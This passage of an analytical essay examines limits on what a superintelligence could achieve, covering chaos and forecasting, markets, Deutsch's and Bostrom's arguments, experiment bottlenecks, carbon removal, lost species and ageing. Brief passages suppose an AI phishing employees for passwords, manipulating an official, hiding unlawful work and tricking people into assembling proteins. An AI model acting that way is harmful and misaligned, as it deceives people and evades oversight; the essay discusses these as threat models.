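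The critic is right about the theorems, since nobody has proved where the limit lies for band gaps. The figures for GW describe the methods of their time. Someone designing a solar cell also needs only one suitable material, and can choose from those for which the approximations work well. But the physicist is right that saying a superintelligence "would find another way" is not evidence that another way exists. The physicist also pointed out that an exact solution would not be enough to predict the band gap of an actual block of silicon, which depends on impurities, temperature and pressure that have to be measured.

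How much the errors matter depends largely on whether the designer can run tests along the way. Suppose a designer chooses materials using an approximate calculation, and one in four works as intended. If the designer makes and tests ten of them, the chance that at least one works is about 94%, assuming the failures are independent. Now suppose a device needs five new materials, each designed to work with the one before. Without tests, the chance that all five work is about one in a thousand. Testing ten candidates at each stage raises this to about 75%, but the designer has to wait for five rounds of laboratory work.

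## How far can chaotic systems be predicted or controlled?

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they change the outcome. The weather is the best-known example. Even with a perfect theory and unlimited computing power, forecasting a chaotic system far ahead would require measuring its present state with a precision that nobody can reach. This limit on forecasting is one of the firmest limits on a superintelligence, but people often get what they want from chaotic systems without a long forecast.

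### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's initial error is δ and errors grow at a rate λ, so that after a time t the error is δ × e^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the *prediction horizon*:

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurement extends the forecast horizon very little, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. On a hypothetical planet where errors in temperature forecasts double every day, a forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees can predict five days ahead. Measurements a million times more precise add only 20 days, because a million is about 2²⁰, and a further millionfold improvement adds another 20. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰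 degrees.

Even this formula may be too optimistic about the weather. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors at the smallest scales in the atmosphere grow fastest. Suppose errors take four days to spread from large storms to the whole weather pattern, two days to reach large storms from features half their size, one day for the step before that, and so on. However small the initial error is, it reaches the whole weather pattern within eight days, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds eight. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this rapid growth the "real" butterfly effect. Where this effect holds, even perfecting the measurements can't extend the forecast horizon beyond a fixed limit.

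### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead a ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. The ball moves without friction between three round discs, which have a radius R of 2 centimetres and are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. If the ball hits a disc slightly to one side of the expected spot, it meets the curved edge at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles this difference, and the ball then drifts away from its predicted path until it reaches the next disc. The error therefore grows by a factor of at least 2L/R, here 5, with every bounce. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to make the ball miss a disc it should have hit in the centre. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for longer than that.

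The figure of 12 bounces is probably too low. Heninger says that quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, but this limit depends on the ball's mass. For an 80-gram steel ball, it is closer to 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces to be predicted. This correction barely weakens the argument, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

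In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson imagine a superintelligence with as much thinking power as one likes, so that any limit on it also applies to weaker intelligences. They argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when a system is chaotic, because an agent that can't predict the system can't plan around it.

Pinball is an awkward example for this argument because some people are extremely good at it. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the discs by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes Branwen's reply that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on. Another comment points out that Heninger's conclusion would have been the same if the calculation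 had given 120 bounces or 1,200. The calculation estimates how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path between the discs, which has little to do with the score.

An agent playing pinball can therefore choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, but this doesn't help when the task is to predict such an event. For example, if a superintelligence has to name the disc the ball will hit on its fortieth bounce, and nobody may touch the table, it can do little better than guess.

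### Prediction and control

An agent that can't predict a system's path may still be able to predict its statistics. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but past records give a good idea of the likely range. Climate consists of such statistics, so restoring the pre-industrial climate would not require daily forecasts for years ahead. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at this kind of prediction. They add that the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, and those of others depend on how the system starts.

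An agent may also be able to control what it can't predict. The physicist Freeman Dyson summed up von Neumann's hopes for computers in meteorology as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces this line to Dyson's recollection of a talk at Princeton around 1950, though people often quote it as von Neumann's own words. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), von Neumann himself listed weather modification as a possible outcome when he applied for funding for computer weather forecasts in 1950.

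Control can work without long forecasts because the controller can keep measuring. Suppose a camera locates the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre and a device corrects its course once per bounce. The error grows to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the ball could stay between the discs indefinitely. The prediction horizon has to be longer than the delay between corrections, but it can be far shorter than the game. A comment on Heninger's essay makes the same point about experimental fusion reactors. The hot gas inside them is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple control systems hold it in place.

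Small changes have large effects in a chaotic system, but an agent can use them to steer the system only if it knows the system's state more precisely than the size of its own nudge. Some replies go further and claim that an arbitrarily weak influence would be enough, which is true only under this condition. A flap of a butterfly's wings might redirect a storm weeks later, but so might countless other disturbances of the same size, and the agent would have to know about all of them. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun showed that small, well-timed nudges can keep a famous three-variable chaotic model by Lorenz in one of its two typical patterns. The atmosphere has vastly more variables, and nobody has steered a real storm this way.

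Control also requires continued access because, as a commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* notes, a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wants once contact is lost. Another point in the same discussion is that opponents on the spot can cancel a distant planner's nudge with much less intelligence than the planner has, if they can notice the disturbance and correct it quickly. How well a superintelligence could control a chaotic system therefore depends on its sensors and what it can physically move, as well as on its reasoning.

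### Forecasting the weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have long put the limit of day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. The figure goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. In later simulations, researchers ran a model twice from almost identical starting points, and the two runs stayed usefully similar for about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

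*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) argues that the true limit may be much longer. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on several decades of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, then repeats the process from its own output. They ran it from a date in 2020 and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how to change each number in the starting snapshots to reduce the error, made a small change in that direction, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first for the opening two days and then for longer and longer periods.

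For 732 starting times, the adjusted snapshots reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim also adjusted 61 cases over 32 days, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reason that if small errors destroyed all forecasts within two weeks, no starting snapshot should lead to a good forecast of the real weather after a month.

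However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. In effect, Vonich and Hakim controlled a simulated atmosphere by looking for the small change to the starting snapshot that would take it where they wanted. GraphCast is chaotic too, with small errors doubling about once a day, so small changes can have large effects. A good match might therefore mean that the change corrected a measurement error, or only that it made up for faults in GraphCast. To find out, they gave the adjusted snapshots to a second network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. At four days its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

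Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), gives more reason to doubt the 30-day figure. They left the snapshots unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted the snapshots. Since both methods work about as well, a good fit can't show whether the snapshots or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then fitted a separate adjustment to GraphCast for each day of the forecast, and the error fell by 87%. Such a flexible method can more easily overfit, matching one stretch of weather without correcting any real fault. They write that this experiment raises uncertainty about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts, and they ask where meaningful forecasting ends and overfitting begins.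 When they accepted a change to the snapshots only if it also helped Pangu-Weather, that network's error fell by 21% on average over ten days, up from 14% without this check. This suggests that some of the corrections are real, though the two networks may share some errors.

GraphCast may also be unable to test the two-week limit, because AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. In physics-based models, these errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small, fast processes such as the growth of individual clouds. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that advance in steps of 24 hours and of one hour. Small errors in the one-hour version grew much more like those in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3. Some of that loss may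 come from running the model on its own output 24 times as often. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may barely affect large weather systems, in which case leaving them out does little harm to AI forecasts. This question is unsettled. The two-week limit is less certain than it once seemed, but no one has shown that real forecasts could reach 30 days.

AI weather models have already overturned a different claim of impossibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what followed. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and about forty years of records were enough for them to rival the best physics-based models.

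Some forecasts beyond two weeks are possible because parts of the climate system change slowly. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to predict only these slow components and ignore the details. It roughly matched the leading European physics-based system and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports a gain of two to eight days in predicting a slow tropical weather pattern that influences hurricanes and heatwaves elsewhere. But AI models can get the long-run statistics badly wrong. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year, and some drifted away from realistic conditions or stopped reproducing the seasons.

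### Societies and markets

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the argument from weather to people. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess or mathematics, but says most real decisions concern societies, markets and other systems whose future is uncertain. Extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in these cases because there isn't enough reliable information. Crime statistics, for example, may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime, or exactly when.

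Some evidence supports him. In a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, including their school grades at 15. The teams had thousands of pieces of information about more than 4,000 families, collected since the children were born. Even the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple formula with four variables. But the contest tested what people could extract from one dataset. A superintelligence might collect better data, though it couldn't make up for missing data by thinking harder.

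Heylighen's other evidence is weaker. He cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did worse than people on open-ended research. The study covered only two projects and measured only what those agents could do, so it doesn't establish where a limit lies. He also suggests that AI's modest effect on employment so far may partly reflect its poor grasp of the real world. That effect also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, so it is weak evidence of how predictable societies are.

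Markets are hard to predict mainly because of competition, not chaos. If traders learned that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise at once. This removes most profitable patterns. But a tiny edge can still add up, as it does in chess. The Medallion fund, run by mathematicians and physicists, reportedly earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, although one of its managers said that it was right on only 50.75% of its trades. With 100,000 independent bets of equal size at those odds, the chance of an overall loss is about one in a million. Heylighen is right that returns diminish even here, since the fund has had to stay fairly small to keep its own trades from moving prices against it. A superintelligence would face the same problem and would also have to compete with other AI systems.

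To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people in such fields, Heylighen would need evidence that people have already found most of the useful patterns. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes this objection to arguments from chaos in general. Chaos also limits human planning, yet people have achieved a great deal and expect to achieve more. Anyone who argues that little is left for a superintelligence to find must therefore also explain why human progress is about to stop. The success of AI weather models suggests that people can miss patterns even in a field they have studied intensively.

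Heninger and Johnson hope that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, but it would probably protect them only in some cases. Suppose an attacker sends a deceptive message to 5,000 employees, and each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing a password. If they decide independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will reveal a password, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance who it will be. Getting one official to follow a detailed plan for months is much harder. The attacker would have to stay in touch and adjust the approach whenever the official did something unexpected, which would give the official and others more chances to notice the manipulation.

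## What separates the physically possible from what can be achieved?

The limits of physics, logic and complexity allow a huge number of things that nobody has done. Some thinkers believe that a sufficiently capable mind could eventually do almost all of them. The physicist David Deutsch made the best-known argument for this view, but it depends heavily on one condition.

### "Given the right knowledge"

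The central claim of David Deutsch's 2011 book, which Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, is that any change to the physical world "in a given time with given resources" is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". One of Deutsch's examples, according to Sivers's notes in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a simple fusion reactor. Physicists are confident that no law forbids one, so Deutsch concludes that building it can only be a matter of knowing how.

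In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch argues that if a task faced an obstacle that no knowledge could ever overcome, that fact would itself be a law of nature, so the task would be forbidden. He calls every other obstacle "parochial", meaning that people happen to lack the knowledge or wealth to overcome it. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) defines a task as possible if there is no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably something could perform it.

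*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the charge that Deutsch's argument is a tautology, since of course we can solve a problem if we know how to solve it. The charge is partly fair, because the argument counts every permanent obstacle as a law of nature, and nobody has a complete list of those laws. But Deutsch does deny the common belief that some tasks are consistent with every law and still impossible for any mind forever, though he doesn't promise that anyone will find the knowledge to do them.

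This makes forecasting difficult, because a task that physics allows may require knowledge that someone has no practical way to get. No law of physics prevents the attacker who lacks a 256-bit key from unlocking the computer, and someone who knows the key can do so in a second, but the attacker may have no practical way to learn it.

The claim that "a fusion reactor is achievable" may be true, but it doesn't imply when one could be built. Specifying the time and resources doesn't help much. If we ask whether a particular company could build a reactor within a year from what it owns today, the task still falls into one of Deutsch's two categories, but we usually can't tell which.

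Deutsch calls a task *pharaonic* if it includes making the necessary machines and gathering the materials, after the biblical pharaoh who ordered the Israelites to find their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Most questions about what a superintelligence could do concern pharaonic tasks, because they ask what is achievable in practice.

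### Bostrom's conjecture and Drexler's machines

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned a similar idea into a prediction, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He argues that if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions would then affect only the order in which capabilities arrive. If people neglected a technology, progress elsewhere would make it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort was enough.

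Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but too hard to develop however long people try, or people could develop it but never do. Even if the conjecture is true, it has no deadline, so we can't use it to tell whether a capability will take ten years or ten thousand.

To find out which technologies are possible, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science. An engineer uses established physics to calculate how a device would behave, even though nobody can build it yet. Fourmilab, in a review of one of Drexler's books, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. He had no idea how to build the engines, the tanks or the guidance system. The core of his argument was one equation:

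change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much with fuel as without, which is difficult but feasible. The first satellite went up 54 years later, on a rocket that burned kerosene.

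Drexler applied the same method to machines that would build products by positioning molecules one at a time. *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his description of this work as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a molecular gripper would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms where they were needed. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such grippers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules inside every cell. In 2006 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such manufacturing would eventually reach.

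That conclusion seems right, and it shows where the method works best. Tsiolkovsky needed a few quantities that chemists and astronomers could measure. A molecular factory would depend on a long series of untried reactions, and a wrong estimate for one might ruin the design. Bostrom accepts that theoretical applied science won't always produce a definite yes or no, but he considers it arguably the best method available.

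### Existence proofs from nature

Drexler's point about enzymes is an *existence proof from nature*, an inference that something is physically possible because a natural system already does it. Birds proved that heavier-than-air machines could fly long before anyone built one. This kind of evidence has one advantage over a calculation, because it holds even if our theories are wrong.

However, a natural example shows only what is possible under its own conditions. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years. But it holds its hot gas together with the gravity of an entire star, and even at its centre it produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap. A power station with so little output for its size would be useless. Engineers have to make a much hotter gas and hold it in some other way, and the Sun is no evidence that their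 way will work.

An existing example shows that something is possible, but not how to build it. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human brain, and people still can't build one from raw materials. Smalley could accept that cells assemble proteins and still doubt that similar machines could assemble a computer.

An existence proof may also show only that a state is possible, not that we can reach it from our current one. The Earth had a pre-industrial climate in 1750, so such a climate is possible, but how hard it would be to restore depends on what has happened since.

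### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence would help once people already have plenty of it. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He calls the benefit of a little extra intelligence its *marginal return*. The factors that keep this return low vary from task to task.

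Sometimes the data are missing. Amodei's example is particle physics, where physicists have proposed many ingenious theories but lack the measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might not do much better until someone built a larger accelerator. Deutsch says the simplest device for making a single Higgs particle out of hydrogen may well be kilometres across, so getting the data might require a huge construction project.

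Experiments also take time, however fast the AI thinks, and Genewein and colleagues note that simulations can't always replace them. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes, but a mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and a trial of a treatment for ageing may need years.

Waiting matters most when each step depends on the one before. If thinking makes up a share p of a project, and an AI does that part s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

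1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the AI thinks 10,000 times faster than people. It would finish a project that was 90% thinking and 10% waiting just under 10 times faster, and one that was half waiting only about twice as fast. Thinking even faster would barely change either figure. The AI would also have to shorten the waiting, perhaps by running experiments side by side or finding a route with fewer steps.

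Manufacturing is slow too, and it costs money. According to Fourmilab's review, people could almost certainly build a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, given unlimited funds and a few decades. Nobody has unlimited funds, and an AI would have to earn, borrow or steal the money.

People may also refuse permission. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* gives the examples of American healthcare and defence procurement. An AI might have creative ideas for reforming both, but people have had such ideas for decades, and the political will to act on them is missing. An AI that ignored the law would not need a permit, but it would have to hide its work or defend it, which could also take time.

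Greater skill can make up for some shortages, but *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to show that this has limits. It puts the rating of the program AlphaZero at about 3500 and estimates that losing its queen before the game would cut its effective strength to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably win. That estimate now looks too low, at least for fast games, in which LeelaQueenOdds, a program trained specially for this handicap, has beaten strong masters. Some handicap must be too large for any program to overcome, but it is hard to work out in advance how large.

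Amodei nevertheless thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He doesn't expect AI systems that build better AI systems to change this much. In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, he writes that the effect of AI will eventually be limited by "non-intelligence factors". A commenter there doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided with many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic.

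The commenter is right that Amodei's figures are not a ceiling. They are his judgement about one field, and they concern a weaker kind of AI than superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), though he imagines millions of copies working together. But to work out how much faster a particular project would go, we need to know which steps it requires, not just that someone might find a way around a bottleneck.

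### Progress may stall early

So far we have assumed that the AI is as capable as its hardware and the laws of physics allow, but it might fall well short of that. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, lists several places where an intelligence explosion could stop before reaching the limits of intelligence itself, though people sometimes tacitly assume it wouldn't. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may make poor use of whatever computer it runs on. The available training data may leave out skills that people never write down. Or the first AI in the series may have a flaw that its successors can't remove.

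Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could lose a game that favors its opponent. It would also have only one star's energy for a long time, because the other stars are so far away.

Ord also expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, while training a better model takes months and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI may shorten all of these times considerably, but he thinks it very unlikely that they can shrink to zero. If each round improved the AI by the same percentage and took the same minimum time, progress would settle into exponential growth. That could still be dangerously fast. Ord points out that even a tenfold speedup in AI research would produce a decade of progress each year.

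Two superintelligences could therefore have very different abilities even though the same laws of physics apply to both, and someone who reasons only from physical limits will miss this.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do. In a 2008 story, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. In 2022 he described a scenario in which an AI designs proteins, orders them online from laboratories and gets someone to mix them into the first stage of a microscopic factory.

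Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect strong limits on how quickly AI can acquire knowledge, because large experiments on people and institutions can harm society. Engineers had impressive prototypes of self-driving cars, for example, long before the cars had driven enough miles to show that they were safe.

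In the apple example, three webcam frames could not show that general relativity was true. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions differ from those of Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, while a webcam can locate an apple only to about one part in a thousand. The AI might still think of general relativity, and Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be one hypothesis among others. In an opposing thought experiment, Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a modern AI model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models but only on the science known before Newton. Neither thought experiment is evidence about real systems, but both raise the question of how much information the available data contain.

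Existing data sometimes contain more than people have noticed. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the discrepancy 56 years later. A better thinker might have explained it sooner, without new measurements.

An experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, so picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about twenty such experiments (2²⁰ is about a million). Scientists whose experiments provide only a tenth of a bit each will need around two hundred. A superintelligence could reduce that to about twenty by choosing more informative experiments, but no lower. If each experiment lasts a week and depends on the previous result, the work takes at least twenty weeks, though an AI that can plan all twenty in advance can run them together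 and finish in one week. An instrument that produces a detailed image instead of a yes or no might reduce the number of experiments further.

The answer depends on the field. In mathematics and much of programming, an AI can test its ideas at the speed of its own hardware, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weak there. It is much stronger in medicine and public policy. Yudkowsky's protein factory lies in between, but it requires many new parts to work together almost at once. The usual precedent, AlphaFold, learned from structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring. Nobody has yet shown an AI replacing decades of experiments in a field where such data did not already exist.

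*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a more plausible way for a superintelligence to design a fusion power plant. It would start with known ways of confining the hot gas, run imperfect simulations, and choose the experiments that would teach it the most. Its simulations and experiments might be better than ours, but it would still need several rounds of building and testing.

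### Restoring the pre-industrial climate

Genewein and colleagues leave some tasks undecided, including returning the climate to its pre-industrial state, but we can calculate what the largest part of that task, removing carbon dioxide (CO₂) from the air, would require.

Before industrialisation the air contained about 280 parts per million of CO₂, and it now contains about 425. Each part per million weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so someone would have to remove roughly 1,100 billion tonnes. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to separate a gas from a mixture. For each mole of CO₂, which weighs 44 grams, it is

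RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant (8.3 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature and x is the fraction of the air that is CO₂. This comes to between 19 and 20 kilojoules per mole, or about 0.45 gigajoules per tonne. The total is about 500 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), a little less than the 600 or so that the world uses in a year. The Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in under an hour.

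Existing machines that capture CO₂ from the air need far more, typically 6 to 10 gigajoules per tonne. At that rate, the job would take as much energy as the world uses in 11 to 19 years. A superintelligence might design much better machines, but they could save at most about 95% of this energy.

The amount of CO₂ to remove would also grow during the work. The oceans have absorbed about a quarter of what people have emitted, some 700 billion tonnes, and would gradually release much of it as the level in the air fell. The eventual total could approach 1,800 billion tonnes, and removing it would take at least about 800 exajoules. People also emit around 40 billion tonnes a year, and those emissions would have to stop or be removed as well.

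None of this makes the task impossible, but it is harder to say how quickly anyone could build the equipment. One of the largest plants so far, Stratos in Texas, is designed to capture 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Removing 1,100 billion tonnes within fifty years would take 44,000 plants of that size. If the industry started with one and doubled every 2.4 years, roughly as fast as the world's solar capacity has grown since 2010, it would need about 37 years to get there. Doubling every year would shorten this to about 15 years. Factories that could copy themselves in a week, as Drexler's machines might, would shorten it far more, but nobody knows whether they would work.

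Removing 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would also cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year, even at $100 per tonne, which is well below current prices. Governments would have to agree on who pays, where to store the gas, and whether to restore the old climate, since a few regions benefit from warmer weather.

Other methods could avoid some of these problems. The 500 exajoules are a minimum only for methods that extract pure CO₂. Some kinds of crushed rock react with the gas without any outside energy, but each tonne of CO₂ takes roughly a tonne of rock, which people must mine, grind and spread. An AI could lower the temperature much sooner by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. We know this can work because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. But the particles would leave the CO₂ in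 place, so the oceans would stay more acidic than before, and rainfall would not return exactly to its old pattern.

Whether the climate counts as restored depends on what one measures. The average surface temperature could perhaps return to its 1850 level within decades if governments cooperate. Lost glaciers would grow back only as fast as snow fell on them, and the deep ocean would take centuries to cool. As far as anyone knows, a superintelligence could do little to speed up either process.

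### Species that left no DNA

Genewein and colleagues ask about biodiversity as well as climate. Some biodiversity is permanently lost because the information needed to restore it no longer exists anywhere an AI could reach.

DNA breaks down after death. In 2012 Morten Allentoft and colleagues studied bones of the moa, a group of extinct giant birds from New Zealand, and estimated that half of the DNA fragments of a certain length are lost every 521 years at about 13°C. Cold slows the decay, and researchers have read DNA fragments about two million years old from frozen ground in Greenland. Museums also hold skins and bones of some recently extinct animals, such as the passenger pigeon. But many insects, snails and other small animals have died out without anyone keeping a specimen, and their DNA may vanish quickly in warm, wet soil.

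Suppose an island bird died out in 1850 and left no DNA. Its lineage had split from that of its closest living relative two million years earlier. Birds have about 1.2 billion letters of DNA, and each letter has about a two in a billion chance of changing each year, so about five million letters would have changed in the lost bird's own line. By comparing living relatives, a superintelligence could work out much of the common ancestor's DNA, but most of the later changes left no trace in any living bird. Even if it knew which letters had changed, each would have three possible replacements, giving about 10 to the power of 2.4 million combinations. Old drawings or descriptions might reveal the colour of the feathers, but that would determine only a tiny share of the letters.

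Strictly speaking, the laws of physics preserve the information in the bird's genome, just as they preserve a bit that a computer erases. It survives in the motions of countless molecules and in heat and light that have left the Earth. But the light that left in 1850 is now more than 170 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it. Someone who had the genome might one day recreate the bird, but no superintelligence could recover the genome except by a guess that would almost certainly be wrong and that nobody could check.

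An approximate restoration is still possible. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences presented wolf pups as revived dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company had made 20 changes to grey wolf DNA, guided by DNA from dire wolf fossils, and many biologists replied that the pups were still grey wolves. A superintelligence could presumably make far more changes, and even without the lost bird's DNA it could design a bird that ate the same fruit and spread the same seeds. That might be enough to save a forest that depended on the original.

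## Could a superintelligence cure ageing?

Whether ageing counts as cured also depends on what one measures. A treatment that keeps people fit until they die at 90 is very different from one that makes a 90-year-old young again. Genewein and colleagues put "cure" in quotation marks when they warn that even a superintelligence might not manage it. No known law of nature forbids a cure in any sense of the word, but nobody knows how to achieve the more ambitious kinds. Even if a superintelligence quickly found a treatment, it might still need years to show that the treatment worked.

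### What a cure could mean

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adults' death rates rise exponentially with age. If a person's yearly risk of dying is m₀ now, then t years later it will be about

m₀ × 2^(t/8)

so it doubles every eight years. Someone whose risk is 1 in 1,000 at 40, which is roughly typical of a rich country, has a risk of about 3% at 80. The rates of chronic diseases such as cancer and heart disease double at about the same pace, as Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience*.

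Curing a single disease would add little to life because, under Gompertz's law, an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give each person the death rate of someone eight years younger, and add only about eight years of life. Curing cancer, which causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries, would add about three years.

A cure for ageing could mean at least four things. The table shows what each would do for people whose yearly risk of dying is 1 in 1,000 at age 40.

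| Kind of cure | What happens to death rates | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|---|
| None | double every 8 years | 87 |
| More healthy years | need not change | 87 |
| Slower ageing | double every 16 years from age 40 | 119 |
| Death rates that stop rising | stay at 1 in 1,000 from age 40 | about 730 |
| Reversal in old people | fall at 80 to the level of a 40-year-old, then rise as before | 127, among those who reach 80 |

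These can overlap. Slower ageing would also bring more healthy years because, as *Tragedy and delight* explains, people would have less age-related illness at any given age. Repeated reversal could stop death rates from rising, for example if a treatment made people biologically eight years younger and they took it every eight years. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), Aubrey de Grey argued that even modest success in extending life could lead to much larger gains, because people who live a little longer may still be alive when better treatments arrive.

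At a constant risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of surviving another t years is 0.999ᵗ, which falls to one half after about 690 years. Only about one person in 22,000 would live another 10,000 years, and everyone would eventually die. Even the "medical immortality" that *Should we treat aging as a disease?* discusses, in which neither disease nor age can kill anyone, leaves people vulnerable to accidents and murder.

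The age at which death rates stop rising also matters. According to *The Genetics of Extreme Longevity*, the number of people still alive roughly halves with each year after 100. If the risk of death stopped rising at that point, a person would still have only an even chance of living another year. Death rates may already level off without any treatment. In 2018 Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues studied 3,836 Italians aged 105 or more and found that their yearly risk of death levelled off at about one half, though critics suspect that errors in recorded ages produced the effect. A superintelligence that stopped death rates from rising after 105 would therefore have achieved almost nothing, so the target has to specify the age at which the rise stops.

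### Claims that ageing is inevitable

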